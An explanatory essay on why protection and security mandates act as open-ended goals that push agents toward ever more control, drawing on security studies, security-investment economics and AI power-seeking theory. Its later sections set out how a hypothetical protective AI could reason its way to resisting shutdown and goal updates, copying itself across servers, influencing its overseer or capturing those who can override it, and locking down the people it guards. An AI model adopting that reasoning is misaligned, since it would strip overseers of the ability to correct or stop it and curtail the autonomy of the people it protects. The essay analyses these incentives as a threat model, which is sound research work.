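# Protection and security mandates as open-ended drives toward control

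## What a protective mandate asks for

A protective mandate is an instruction to keep a person, a system or a country safe from harm. Parents give one to a babysitter, legislatures give one to a security service, and researchers now train AI agents to carry one out on computer networks. Unlike an order to build a bridge or deliver a parcel, a protective mandate has no result that completes it. A babysitter who has kept a child safe until nine o'clock still has to keep the child safe at ten. Whoever holds the mandate can nearly always find a remaining danger and a further measure against it, and many of those measures involve watching people, restricting them or deciding for them.

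### Goals to achieve and goals to maintain

Computer scientists who program autonomous agents define this difference precisely. Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022), in *Quantifying the progress of goals in intelligent agents*, distinguish achievement goals from maintenance goals in belief-desire-intention agents, which are programs that hold beliefs about the world, goals, and plans they have adopted for reaching those goals. An agent with an achievement goal brings about a state of the world and then drops the goal. A courier robot whose goal is "parcel at number 12" is finished once the parcel is there. An agent with a maintenance goal has to keep a state true indefinitely, which means monitoring it, preventing its loss where possible and restoring it where prevention fails. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, makes the same distinction for self-driving cars,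 using the terms transient and invariant goals. Parking is a transient goal, while never colliding with anything is an invariant one that stays in force whatever else the car is doing.

*Estimating the Progress of Maintenance Goals* (Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith, 2015) describes a Mars rover that must keep its battery at 30 per cent or more while it studies a rock and surveys a canyon. Keeping the battery charged never completes this goal. The goal ends when it stops being relevant, which in this example happens once the rover has explored both sites. New discoveries can delay that end. After studying the rock, the rover rates the goal as 50 per cent complete, but it then finds four priority targets in the canyon and lowers its estimate to 20 per cent, because it has now dealt with one site out of five. A goal like "Keep my mother safe" has no such list of sites, and it lapses when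 somebody withdraws it or the mother dies.

The rover can protect its battery by stopping to recharge when the charge falls too low, or by driving more slowly and skipping some of the science so that the charge never falls that far. Either works for a battery, because sunlight refills it. But a broken hip at eighty-five or a leaked customer database can't be undone so easily, so a protector who takes such harms seriously has to act before anything goes wrong. Acting early means giving something up, which in the rover's case is speed and science.

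The theory of program correctness makes a related distinction between safety and liveness properties. Manolios and Trefler, in *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness*, credit the computer scientist Leslie Lamport with the informal version, in which a safety property asserts that nothing bad ever happens and a liveness property asserts that something good eventually happens. As the programming newsletter Computer Things explains, a violation of a safety property shows after a finite number of steps, so an observer can tell when things have gone wrong. But no period without a violation, however long, proves that one will never occur. A protector can therefore fail at a particular moment but never reaches a point where the task is complete.

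According to the newsletter, a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. This holds for a rule of caution, which restricts only the system's own conduct, but not for a protective mandate. An idle agent perfectly obeys "Do no harm to her" because the rule covers only what the agent does. "Let no harm come to her" also covers falls on the stairs, burglars, the wrong pills and her own mistakes. An idle agent breaks that instruction the first time any of these harms her, so the protector has to act on people and things other than itself.

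### Principals, agents and control

An agent acts on behalf of a principal, the person or organisation whose instructions it follows. The agent may be a human guard, an institution or a computer program. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes an "entity", which sets goals, from a "system", which the entity deploys to achieve them. The principal need not be the person being protected. For example, a daughter may instruct a carer to look after her mother, and the mother may want something else.

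Few instructions list everything needed to carry them out. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal, not for its own sake. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) describes how agents can generate such goals themselves, as subgoals necessary to achieve a global one. A guard told to protect a building works out without further instruction that they need to know who holds keys to it, and may also work out that they can't protect the building if they are disabled.

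Control here means the power to observe, restrict or direct people and things that could pose a threat. Chin and colleagues use the word more broadly to mean the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, but their account of what this ability requires also explains why protectors want control in the narrower sense. An agent needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbances get in its way ("requisite variety"). If the mandate leaves the list of disturbances open, the amount of capacity needed is open-ended too.

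Whatever measures a protector takes, some risk of harm remains. This residual risk may be tiny, and the woman or the company may be content with it, but an instruction that specifies only "safe" doesn't set a level at which the protector may stop trying to reduce it.

### National security as an ambiguous symbol

The classic analysis of such instructions, Arnold Wolfers's *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol* (1952), concerns countries. By the early Cold War, American politicians across the political spectrum were recommending their policies in the name of national security. Wolfers warned that the phrase might let everyone attach an attractive name to whatever policy they already favoured. In the debates over the St. Lawrence Seaway, a shipping canal with plainly economic purposes, supporters cited its value for wartime defence, while some opponents argued that an enemy could easily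 attack it.

Wolfers, a political scientist at Yale, thought the phrase "national security" had some meaning. He wrote that security in the objective sense measures the absence of threats to values a nation has already acquired, and in the subjective sense the absence of fear for those values. A nation's fear may not match the actual threat. When France asked for extra guarantees against Germany after the First World War, other powers in the League of Nations suspected that it was overly anxious. Nations can also pursue security by different means. In 1919 France and Woodrow Wilson both sought security, but France wanted Germany militarily powerless, while Wilson hoped that fair treatment would remove the wish for revenge. Wolfers concluded that advice to follow the national security interest means little unless someone specifies how much security to seek and by what means.

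Forty-five years later, David Baldwin (1997), in *The concept of security*, thought that scholars had mostly neglected this advice, and he turned it into a checklist. He first amended the definition of security to "a low probability of damage to acquired values". This covers earthquakes, because building codes can't prevent a tremor but can lower the chance that it destroys a city. He then posed seven questions to establish what a given demand for security amounts to.

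1. Security for whom? The answer may be one person, some or all citizens, a state, or the whole international system.
2. For which values? Baldwin's examples include physical safety, economic welfare, autonomy and psychological well-being.
3. How much security? He cites the American general Jacob Devers, who held that "if we are only half secure, we are not secure at all", and sides with the critics of that view. Absolute security is unattainable, so somebody has to choose a degree.
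4. From what threats? Cold War talk of "the Communist threat" often left open whether the speaker feared ideology, economic pressure or armies.
5. By what means? Scholars who equate security with military force prejudge this one.
6. At what cost? The cost of security is whatever else people could have done with the same resources.
7. Over what period? A high fence, a fierce dog and a big gun may protect a householder from the neighbours this year, and befriending them may work better over twenty.

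The first two questions define security as an aim, and the other five make it possible to compare ways of pursuing it. For most purposes, Baldwin asked for at least some indication of whose values are to be secured, which values, how much security and against which threats, but he did not require a full answer to all seven questions every time.

"Keep us safe" falls well short of even that minimum. The word "us" is only a vague answer to the first question, and the protector has to decide everything else. People who draft such instructions can therefore also use the list as a template.

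### Two protectors and their ladders

Two invented cases show how widely that judgement can vary. In one, a daughter installs an AI assistant in the home of her elderly mother, who lives alone, and tells it to keep her mother safe there. In the other, a company gives an AI agent access to its computers and tells it to protect the network. Each AI could take any of the six measures below, which are ordered from least to most control.

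| Step | Assistant in the woman's home | Agent on the company's network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warns her that the stove is still on | Warns administrators about a suspicious login |
| 2 | Watches her rooms through cameras and motion sensors | Records and inspects the traffic of every machine |
| 3 | Reports what it observes to her daughter and doctor without asking her | Plants decoys and deletes software that it judges malicious |
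| 4 | Switches off the stove and locks the cellar stairs | Disconnects suspect machines and rebuilds them from clean copies |
| 5 | Screens her callers and keeps the front door locked | Suspends employees' accounts and limits which programs and outside connections they may use |
| 6 | Decides about her medicines, her money and whether she goes out | Sets the company's security rules itself, without approval from the administrators |

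The order of neighbouring steps is debatable, but it is more important that each step deals with a danger the earlier ones leave. The woman may not hear the warning. The camera may show her on the floor an hour before anyone can get there, and the daughter who receives a report may be abroad. Locking the cellar prevents a fall there but does nothing about a phone scammer who wants her bank details. The original instruction doesn't specify when the assistant has gone far enough.

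Baldwin's question about values matters in both cases. A locked front door protects the woman's hip but limits her autonomy, and she may value both. In computer security the usual values are confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody tampers with the data) and availability (the systems work when people need them). *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) describes simulated defenders that prioritise one of the three. The defender that prioritised confidentiality allowed substantially less damage to it than an ordinary trained defender did, but the attacker could still compromise machines that mattered for integrity and availability. A company that asks only for its network to be protected has not specified which of these defenders it wants.

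### The claim and the main doubt

The claim to test is that protective mandates push those who hold them toward ever more control. The reasoning, which a formal model can make exact, rests on three premises: the goal is never completed, the risk never reaches zero, and a further step usually lowers it a little. Wolfers described an additional mechanism, in which nations acquire bases and security zones to protect what they already have, and then need to protect the new possessions too. Pushed to its logical conclusion, he wrote, this extension "does not stop short of world domination". The same mechanism works on a small scale in a home, where security cameras can be hacked and so need protection themselves.

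Wolfers did not believe that nations behave this way. Because security is only the absence of an evil, he expected people to experience efforts to achieve it as a burden and to keep those efforts at the lowest level that seems adequate. Parliaments argue over arms budgets even when nobody doubts that more arms would mean more security, because each increase takes resources from something else, and at some point the added security is no longer worth the sacrifice.

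Baldwin developed the same idea into a general argument that a theory in which states always seek more security would be seriously misleading. Some writers rank security above all other values because people can enjoy nothing else without it. Baldwin replied that the same is true of air, water and food, yet a glass of water is worth less to someone drowning in a lake than to someone stranded in a desert. Prehistoric people may have lived in caves for safety, but they went out to find food. A firm always wants more profit because profit is what remains after costs, but a state can sensibly turn down more security when the costs are too high.

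This is a serious objection to the crude form of the claim, which predicts what every protector will do. It is less damaging to the claim about mandates, because the limits both men describe come from outside the mandate, from taxpayers, hunger and other things people want. Wolfers observed that the level of security a nation settles for will often be lower than military leaders and other "particularly security-minded participants" think right. Those participants are closest to holding a protective mandate, and in his account other people hold them back.

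The designer of an AI agent decides whether it has any such brake. *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) trains a network defender using the penalties from a test scenario called CAGE 2. The defender loses 0.1 points for each turn in which an intruder holds a user's machine, 1 point for a server and 10 points if the intruder disrupts the operational server. It also loses 1 point whenever it restores a machine, because restoring disrupts work. If the intrusion would not spread, restoring a user's machine improves the defender's score only when the intruder would otherwise have stayed for more than ten turns. *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2024) uses a simpler reward, (N − N<sup>c</sup>)/N, where N is the number of machines and N<sup>c</sup> is the number the attacker has compromised. This formula includes no penalty for the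 disruption when an employee's computer goes down during the working day.

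## Why the pursuit of safety has no natural end

Suppose a protector guards something, such as a person or a database, that faces a constant hazard rate h, the chance per year that it is harmed given that it has not been harmed yet. Its chance of remaining unharmed for T years is exp(−hT). If h is 2 per cent a year, its chance of remaining unharmed for ten years is exp(−0.2), or 81.9 per cent.

The protector can add units of control, each of which halves the hazard rate. A unit might be a set of cameras, a lock or a rule about who may log in. Real measures don't all reduce risk by the same proportion, but halving fits the premises that each further step lowers the risk and that the risk never reaches zero.

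| Units of control | Hazard rate per year | Survival over 10 years | Gain from the last unit (points) | Survival over 100 years | Gain from the last unit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 81.9% | – | 13.5% | – |
| 1 | 1% | 90.5% | 8.6 | 36.8% | 23.3 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 95.1% | 4.6 | 60.7% | 23.9 |
| 3 | 0.25% | 97.5% | 2.4 | 77.9% | 17.2 |
| 4 | 0.125% | 98.8% | 1.2 | 88.2% | 10.4 |
| 5 | 0.063% | 99.4% | 0.6 | 93.9% | 5.7 |
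| 6 | 0.031% | 99.7% | 0.3 | 96.9% | 3.0 |
| 7 | 0.016% | 99.8% | 0.2 | 98.4% | 1.5 |
| 8 | 0.008% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 99.2% | 0.8 |

Each additional unit of protection raises the chance of survival, but no amount raises it to 100 per cent. An agent that cares only about survival therefore has a reason to acquire more protection however much it already has. That reason weakens as the gains shrink, but it is still enough to act on because the agent has no other concern to weigh against it.

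### What a price does

If the agent considers the drawbacks of acquiring each unit of control as bad as a one-percentage-point drop in its chance of survival, then over ten years it stops after four units, because the fourth adds 1.2 points and the fifth adds only 0.6. Over a hundred years, it stops after seven.

The number of units rises slowly with the horizon T, by exactly one each time T doubles, because doubling T has the same effect on the formula as doubling h, and one more halving cancels it. This assumes that each unit halves the hazard, which is generous about how well control works. If n units instead divide the original hazard by n + 1, so that later units do proportionally less, the agent stops after three units over ten years and twelve over a hundred.

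The agent also takes gradually more control as the points deducted for each unit decrease. Over ten years it takes four units when the deduction is one point, seven when it is a tenth of a point, and ten when it is a hundredth. The stopping point disappears only when the deduction is zero. So the model supports a conditional version of the claim: the drive toward control is unbounded when the agent loses no points for taking control, and it grows with the length of time the agent has to cover.

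Having no downside for the agent is a much weaker condition than having no downside for anyone. Extra precautions have no downside for the network defender whose reward counts only compromised machines, or for the home assistant that keeps the elderly woman's front door locked. The locked door burdens the woman, but that burden restrains the assistant only if somebody has written it into the assistant's objective or given her a way to object.

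### A million paperclips

A protector might keep going even if its task were finite. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that giving an AI a finite goal isn't enough to make it stop. His best-known example is an AI whose goal is to make at least one million paperclips. John Danaher discusses this example in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

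An AI whose goal is to make a million paperclips has good evidence of success once it has made the millionth, but its sensors, counting and memory could all be wrong. An agent that reasons by the rules of probability will therefore never put the chance of failure at exactly zero. If it chooses whatever makes success most probable, it will count again or make a few thousand spare paperclips rather than halt, because either would lower the chance of failure a little. It will prefer a recount to halting even if the recount only cuts that chance from one in a million to one in ten million, which is worth almost nothing.

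Bostrom's earlier paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) makes the same argument about an agent that wants only 32 paperclips, and states the condition it depends on. The agent keeps checking its count, and keeps acquiring resources for more checks, as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. The hazard model likewise assumes that more protection takes nothing away from the agent's other goals. An agent that also wanted to save electricity would stop checking fairly soon.

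Danaher was unsure what to make of the paperclip argument, because so much of it concerns remote possibilities. Its logic is sound for an agent that maximises a probability and values nothing else, but it doesn't show whether a given AI system is such an agent. The obvious fix is to have the AI stop once it is, say, 95 per cent confident that it has met its goal. *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a short online essay, raises the worry that the AI could never be fully certain it had reached 95 per cent either, though a program can act on its estimate without being certain of it.

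A safety goal gives a probability maximiser more to do than a paperclip goal does. Once the paperclips exist, it can only reduce its doubt that they exist and the risk that some go missing. If an assistant is told to "keep her safe until Sunday evening", the outcome is still open on Saturday, and the assistant can change it by locking a door or cancelling a visitor. The deadline ends this task, because nothing the assistant does on Monday can make her safer on Sunday. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the same chapter of Bostrom's book, likewise suggests that short time horizons make long-term investment in infrastructure less valuable. However, most protective mandates have no deadline.

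Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will" describes a superintelligence that cares only about what happens in one small region of space, such as its home planet. It would still have reason to gather resources from far beyond that region, partly to compute better ways of using what lies inside and partly to build stronger defences around it. Bostrom thought that if resources kept getting easier to gather, it might go on building safeguards indefinitely, despite steeply declining returns. The example is extreme, but it shows that an agent protecting something small may still want very large defences.

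### Threats that nobody has listed

So far a "unit of control" has meant something abstract that lowers every danger at once, but many real defences address only one danger. A handrail prevents falls on one staircase, and a software patch fixes one vulnerability. Whether a protector prefers specific or general defences depends largely on what it knows about the threats.

Suppose the hazard of 2 per cent a year is the sum of a hundred separate threats of equal size. A specific defence that removes one of them raises ten-year survival from 81.9 to 82.0 per cent, while a general measure that halves all of them raises it to 90.5 per cent. If one known threat instead accounts for three quarters of the hazard, removing it raises survival to 95.1 per cent. In that case the specific defence is more effective than the general one, and it probably leaves everybody freer as well.

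A protector that doesn't know where danger will come from can't pick out the one threat that matters, but it can acquire things that would help against most threats, such as a view of who comes and goes, the power to shut things off, money, computing capacity, and keys. On a company's network, an agent that can't list next year's attacks can still record all traffic and let only approved programs run. The less the protector knows about the threats, the more it shifts from safeguards against particular hazards to monitoring people and restricting their access.

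Decision theory gives this preference some formal support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers an agent that gains new plans without losing any old ones. If the old plans keep their value and are no harder to use, the agent's best attainable expected value is at least as high as before, because it can always fall back on an old plan. Similarly, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that an agent loses nothing by acquiring free information, since it can still do whatever it would have done without it. By this reasoning, a protector can justify adding one more camera because it can ignore the pictures if they turn out to be useless.

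These results are weaker than they may look. "At least as high" can mean equal, and information that would never change a decision has no value, as Bostrom also noted. The inequality also describes the best available plan, but a trained agent may use its new options badly. Both results ignore cost, so the argument still depends on who pays for the camera.

David Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the thesis that power is valuable to agents with many different goals. The argument about protection depends only on the narrower premise that observing and restricting possible sources of harm helps to prevent harm. For example, a night guard can protect a building better with its keys, even if a chess program or a translator has little use for power.

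### When another unit stops helping

Even without a price on control, the protector may stop because some control creates danger of its own. A locked front door keeps burglars out but can trap the occupant in a fire, and people who are watched or restricted may react in ways that add to the threat. Suppose each unit of control still halves the original hazard but adds 0.05 percentage points a year of new hazard. The total falls from 2 per cent a year to a minimum of about 0.31 per cent at five units, and a sixth unit raises it again. The protector therefore stops at five units even if control is free, whether the horizon is ten years or a hundred.

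The most reassuring exception arises when protective measures create dangers of their own, because a protector that counts those dangers will hold back for the sake of safety alone. But it has to notice the added danger and attribute it to its own measures. If it mistakes the danger for another outside threat, it will respond with more protection.

Other measures do nothing to reduce risk, such as a tenth camera that shows what the other nine show, or a lock when the risk is a stroke. Where no measure can reduce some of the hazard, survival has a ceiling below 100 per cent. For example, if 0.5 percentage points of the annual hazard are irreducible, ten-year survival can't exceed 95.1 per cent. An agent that knows this has no reason to spend anything on the irreducible part, but it still has a reason, though a shrinking one, to work on the rest.

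An agent that wants to protect something for ever may also stop seeking more control if it discounts the future, which means giving less weight to later years. If it discounts at a yearly rate r and faces a yearly hazard rate h, its prospects are worth a fraction r/(r + h) of perfect safety for ever. If each unit of control again subtracts one percentage point, now from this value, the agent stops after seven units at a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, after five at 5 per cent and after three at 20 per cent.

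Discounting limits the pursuit of control less than these numbers suggest, because they are calculated as if the agent spends all the resources for its control today. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom observed that if an agent instead spends resources as it expands, discounting reduces the present value of the resources needed for a future acquisition by the same factor as the present value of its benefit. A guard who discounts heavily will buy few locks this year, but next year's lock, bought with next year's money, will look about as attractive as this year's did. The discount rate limits how far ahead the guard prepares, but it doesn't determine when the preparations end.

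### How much a firm should spend

Economists have studied a protector that does count its costs. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, modelled a firm that decides how much to spend on protecting a set of information such as a customer list. An attack comes with probability t and costs the firm λ dollars if it succeeds. The vulnerability v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm adds no security. Writing L for tλ, the firm's expected loss is vL. If the firm spends z dollars, the probability that an attack succeeds falls from v to S(z, v), and the firm chooses z to make the net benefit as large as possible:

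[v − S(z, v)]L − z

The assumptions about S are close to the premises of the argument about protective mandates. Each extra dollar makes the information safer, but by less than the dollar before. Enough spending can bring the chance of a successful attack arbitrarily close to zero, but no finite amount can eliminate it. The firm still stops at the point where one more dollar would prevent exactly one dollar of expected loss. Its total spending always stays below vL, the expected loss without that spending, because security can't save more than that.

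In one of the paper's examples, a successful attack would cost the firm $400,000, the information is completely vulnerable (v = 1), and investing z dollars in security lowers the probability of a successful attack to v/(1 + 0.00001z). The best investment is $100,000, a quarter of the expected loss, and it leaves an even chance that an attack gets through. If v is one half, the best investment drops to about $41,400. If v is one quarter or less, the firm should spend nothing, because the first dollar would make the information safer but reduce the expected loss by no more than a dollar. In all three cases, a protector told only to keep the information safe would still have a great deal to do.

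The model is best known for a stricter limit. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of the function S, the best investment never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss. In one family, each dollar removes the same share of the remaining vulnerability, so S = v·exp(−az) for some rate a. This is similar to each unit of control halving the hazard rate. At the best investment, the last dollar spent brings one dollar of benefit, so avL·exp(−az) = 1 and z = ln(avL)/a. Dividing z by the expected loss, vL, gives ln(y)/y, where y = avL. This share reaches its maximum of 1/e when y = e.

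In that family, the rate a falls toward zero as the vulnerability approaches 1, which is an economic version of the useless measure. With L again at $400,000 and the paper's productivity figure, investment pays only for vulnerabilities between roughly 0.1 and 0.7. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a firm trying to sell one of its business units. So many people could leak the news that watching employees and business contacts closely enough to stop it may cost more than the secret is worth.

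Gordon and Loeb's 37 per cent limit doesn't apply to protecting an elderly woman's life or a country's power grid. The firm in their model is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about average gains and losses, and a risk-averse decision-maker would spend more. The firm also makes one decision in a single period, faces one threat, and already has some security in place, so new measures carry no fixed start-up costs. Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses and wrote that the model is not intended for the protection of national or public assets.

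The 1/e limit doesn't hold for every firm either. Gordon and Loeb left open whether it applied to all functions that meet their assumptions. The economist Kjell Hausken produced the first counterexamples in 2006 by varying how returns to spending behave. Under a logistic function, for instance, the first dollars achieve little, later ones a lot and the last ones little again, so a firm may sensibly spend nothing when vulnerability is low, then jump to a large investment as it rises. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, objected that Hausken had departed considerably from the original assumptions, and set out to exceed the limit while keeping to them.

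Willemson succeeded with a function under which b dollars buy complete security and any smaller sum z leaves a vulnerability of v(1 − z/b)<sup>k</sup>. With k just above 2, the best investment can come arbitrarily close to half of the expected loss. This function violates the rule that no finite sum buys complete security, but Willemson showed that one can change the tail of the curve to obey the rule without moving the optimum. If one also drops the requirement that the curve's second derivative be continuous, k can approach 1 and the best investment can approach the entire expected loss. This is because when k is close to 1, each dollar buys nearly as much safety as the one before, so if the first dollar is worth spending, nearly all of them are.

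In *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (2021), Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues review this literature and connect the 37 per cent result with log-convexity. This property means that each dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining vulnerability than the dollar before it. Log-convexity guarantees the limit, and Willemson's function lacks it. Whether real security spending has this property is an empirical question. Willemson saw no reason to think that any of the functions in the original paper matches an actual case.

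Further extensions of the Gordon-Loeb model mostly raise the best level of protection. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who chooses a strategy, and finds that the defender's best investment is generally well above the model's prediction. According to Krutilla and colleagues, the limit on what society would want a firm to spend exceeds the firm's own expected loss once harm to outsiders passes 172 per cent of that loss (a threshold that follows from the 1/e rule).

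Krutilla and colleagues also model protection that lasts. The firm builds up a stock of security equipment, software and skills that loses value at a rate δ each year, and the firm discounts the future at a rate r. The best stock falls as either rate rises. In the $400,000 example, with the loss now counted per year, the best stock is still $100,000 if it becomes worthless within the year and the firm does not discount. That stock halves the expected loss. If the stock loses 20 per cent of its value a year and the firm discounts at 5 per cent, the best stock is $300,000, which cuts the expected loss by three quarters. As in the hazard model, a protector that looks further ahead chooses more protection, but still a finite amount.

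All these firms stop spending at some point because the formula subtracts z, the cost of security. Gordon and Loeb mention as a limitation that they did not model conflicts of interest between a firm's senior managers and its chief information security officer, whose job is to prevent breaches. An officer who takes the blame for every breach and doesn't have to fund security has little reason to count that cost. That leaves only the reduction in vulnerability, v − S(z, v), which rises with every dollar spent, so no finite budget maximizes it.

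## How a protector comes to protect itself

A security officer with an unlimited budget would spend part of it on backup power for the alarms and a relief guard in case the first one falls ill. These measures protect the valuables indirectly, by keeping the alarms on and a guard on duty. An AI agent told to protect something can similarly conclude that it should protect itself, even if it has no survival instinct.

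### From chess to guard duty

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the argument its early form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), where he held that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives" because they appear "unless explicitly counteracted". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he added that they apply to anything trying to accomplish something, including committees and companies, unless its goal is "perverse", such as turning itself off.

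Omohundro's usual example is a chess robot, which his *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes in detail. The robot's only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. If somebody unplugs it, it wins no more games, so it has a reason to prevent that. If a roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, and nothing in its goal counts against murder.

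The same derivation works for the AI agent that protects a company's network, and it has four links.

1. The agent can't catch intruders unless it is running, so it has a reason to guard its own operation. Omohundro expects such systems to harden their hardware and spread copies of themselves over several locations.
2. An agent that runs with a different goal may stop protecting the network, so it has a reason to guard its goal. The chess robot would resist an engineer who wanted it to play checkers too, because it would then play less chess. The network agent has a similar reason to resist an update that makes it weigh security against employees' convenience.
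3. An agent with false information guards the wrong machines. It therefore has a reason to store its data redundantly, check them for errors and watch for deception.
4. With more computing power, money and access rights, the agent can inspect more and block more. For the chess robot, Omohundro thought, the same logic would lead to breaking into computers and robbing banks.

To protect itself, a chess robot has to do things unrelated to chess. But the network agent's ordinary work already consists of detecting deception, guarding data and controlling access, so its self-protection may look just like its job, which makes it harder for the company to notice.

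Bostrom generalised the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* as the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because these would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The five he discussed were self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and an agent can pursue a goal without one, as people do when they file tax returns to avoid trouble.

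Bostrom considered goal preservation more fundamental than survival, especially for software that can copy itself. A defender that runs on thirty servers loses little when one of them fails, but changing its objective on all thirty could end the protection.

There are exceptions to the tendency of agents to preserve their goals. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro credited Carl Shulman with the observation that an agent in a conflict may gain by adopting a new goal of retribution, even if doing so harms it, and letting its opponent know. Deterrence is a common way to protect things, so this exception weakens the hope that a protector with a stable goal will also be mild.

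### No date after which it can stop

A protector with an open-ended mandate always has a reason to keep running, because its task is never finished. A courier robot has that reason only until the parcel arrives, or slightly longer if it double-checks the delivery.

In the hazard-rate model, suppose a protector cuts the yearly hazard from 2 to 0.25 per cent, and its measures lapse if somebody switches it off. Switching it off today lowers the chance of survival over ten years from 97.5 to 81.9 per cent, and over a hundred years from 77.9 to 13.5 per cent. The protector therefore loses more by accepting shutdown when its horizon is longer.

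These figures are based on the assumption that protection ends when the protector stops running. A handrail still prevents falls after the assistant that ordered it is gone, while a camera does little if nobody looks at the pictures. An agent that mostly installs safeguards therefore has less reason to keep itself running than one that mostly watches.

An agent's incentive to stay on also depends on whether its goal counts harm that happens after shutdown. The network defender trained on the CAGE 2 penalties loses points while an intruder is present and can never gain any. If switching it off also stopped the count, it would get its best possible score by being off from the start. A defender can therefore favor shutdown if its goal covers only intrusions that happen while it is running, but it has a reason to stay on if the goal covers later intrusions too.

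### When the protected person holds the switch

Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, whose goal doesn't depend on the roboticist's survival, an assistant told to keep an elderly woman safe would fail at its goal if it killed her to stop her from unplugging it.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that an assistant's goal of preserving a woman's welfare protects her less than it seems to. The goal rules out destroying her, but it doesn't rule out making her less likely to switch the assistant off. The assistant could make itself indispensable, influence what she thinks of it, or simply comply with her wishes so that she never has a reason to switch it off. Its choice depends on how it weighs the drawbacks of each option, which the argument doesn't settle.

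The people who can override an agent have less protection from it when its mandate covers a large population. Suppose an agent adds up the welfare of a million people, ten of whom can override it. Even if capturing those ten destroyed all their welfare, the loss would be about a hundred-thousandth of the total. An AI told to keep a country safe might therefore have very little reason, within its goal, to leave its overseers alone. If the mandate is to secure a network, the administrators' welfare may not figure in the goal at all.

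Clark's calculation assumes that the harm falls only on the overseers and that the agent sees no value in being corrected. An agent that expected its overseers to catch its mistakes would have a reason to keep them in charge, and that reason would not weaken as the population grew.

### What the power-seeking theorems count

Omohundro and Bostrom made their arguments in words. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves related results about Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves from state to state and receives rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

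"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. It measures power by averaging the best result the agent could get under many different reward functions. Suppose each state has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state gets an average of one half per step. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in gets an average of two thirds, because it picks the better one.

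The theorem concerns environments with certain symmetries, including many in which somebody can shut the agent down. In these environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the idea with the video game Pac-Man, simplified to three possible outcomes:

```
            ┌─ left ──── ghost (Pac-Man dies)
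  Pac-Man ──┤
            │            ┌─ cherry
            └─ right ────┤
                         └─ apple
```

There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Two make the ghost the best outcome and four make a piece of fruit the best, so Pac-Man should go right under four of the six goals. "Most" in the theorem refers to this kind of count, over rearranged versions of each reward function, and not to an estimate of which goals engineers will choose.

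If "left" means accepting shutdown and "right" leads to a choice between guarding the front door and guarding the back door, the count is the same. But a protective mandate is one particular goal, and going left may well be best for it. That depends on how the goal ranks shutdown, which is the question Omohundro's argument addresses.

Turner and Tadepalli also showed that the tendency arises even without optimal decisions, as long as changing an agent's settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to a larger set. Their examples include a rule that goes left if its setting is 1 and right if it is any number from 2 to 6. The result doesn't apply to a rule that goes left whatever its setting. An AI system that accepted shutdown whatever its other goals would be a similar exception.

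In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) considered only the goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training, because training does not produce goals at random. For instance, an agent trained on levels of the game CoinRun with the coin at the far end may learn to fetch the coin or to reach the end, since both goals fit its behaviour. When tested on levels with the coin elsewhere, an agent ignored it and ran to the end.

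Suppose a trained agent enters a new situation in which it can shut down or continue. Training never covered these states, so a goal can assign them any rewards and still fit the training. The agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, but it can receive the reward for another state repeatedly if it can keep returning there. If there are n such states, at least n of the fitting goals favour avoiding shutdown for every one that favours shutting down. With nine states, at least nine in ten of the fitting goals favour avoiding shutdown.

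For this proof, Krakovna and Kramar assumed that the agent learns a goal, that training selects this goal at random from the goals that fit its training, and that the agent gives the future a lot of weight. The agent must also be unable to return from the new situation to any state it met in training, and no reward may be negative. A defender scored only by penalties violates the last condition.

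The theorems show how certain assumptions produce an incentive to avoid shutdown, but none of the three papers establishes that any particular AI system meets them. Turner and Tadepalli note in a footnote that training an agent with a reward doesn't guarantee that the agent will pursue it.

### Taking resources from next door

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives a formal model of the link from protection to resources. It divides a universe into regions. The agent values the final state of some regions and may be indifferent to others, but it can use resources from any region anywhere. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions that returns the resources it uses and yields new ones, as solar panels eventually produce more energy than went into making them.

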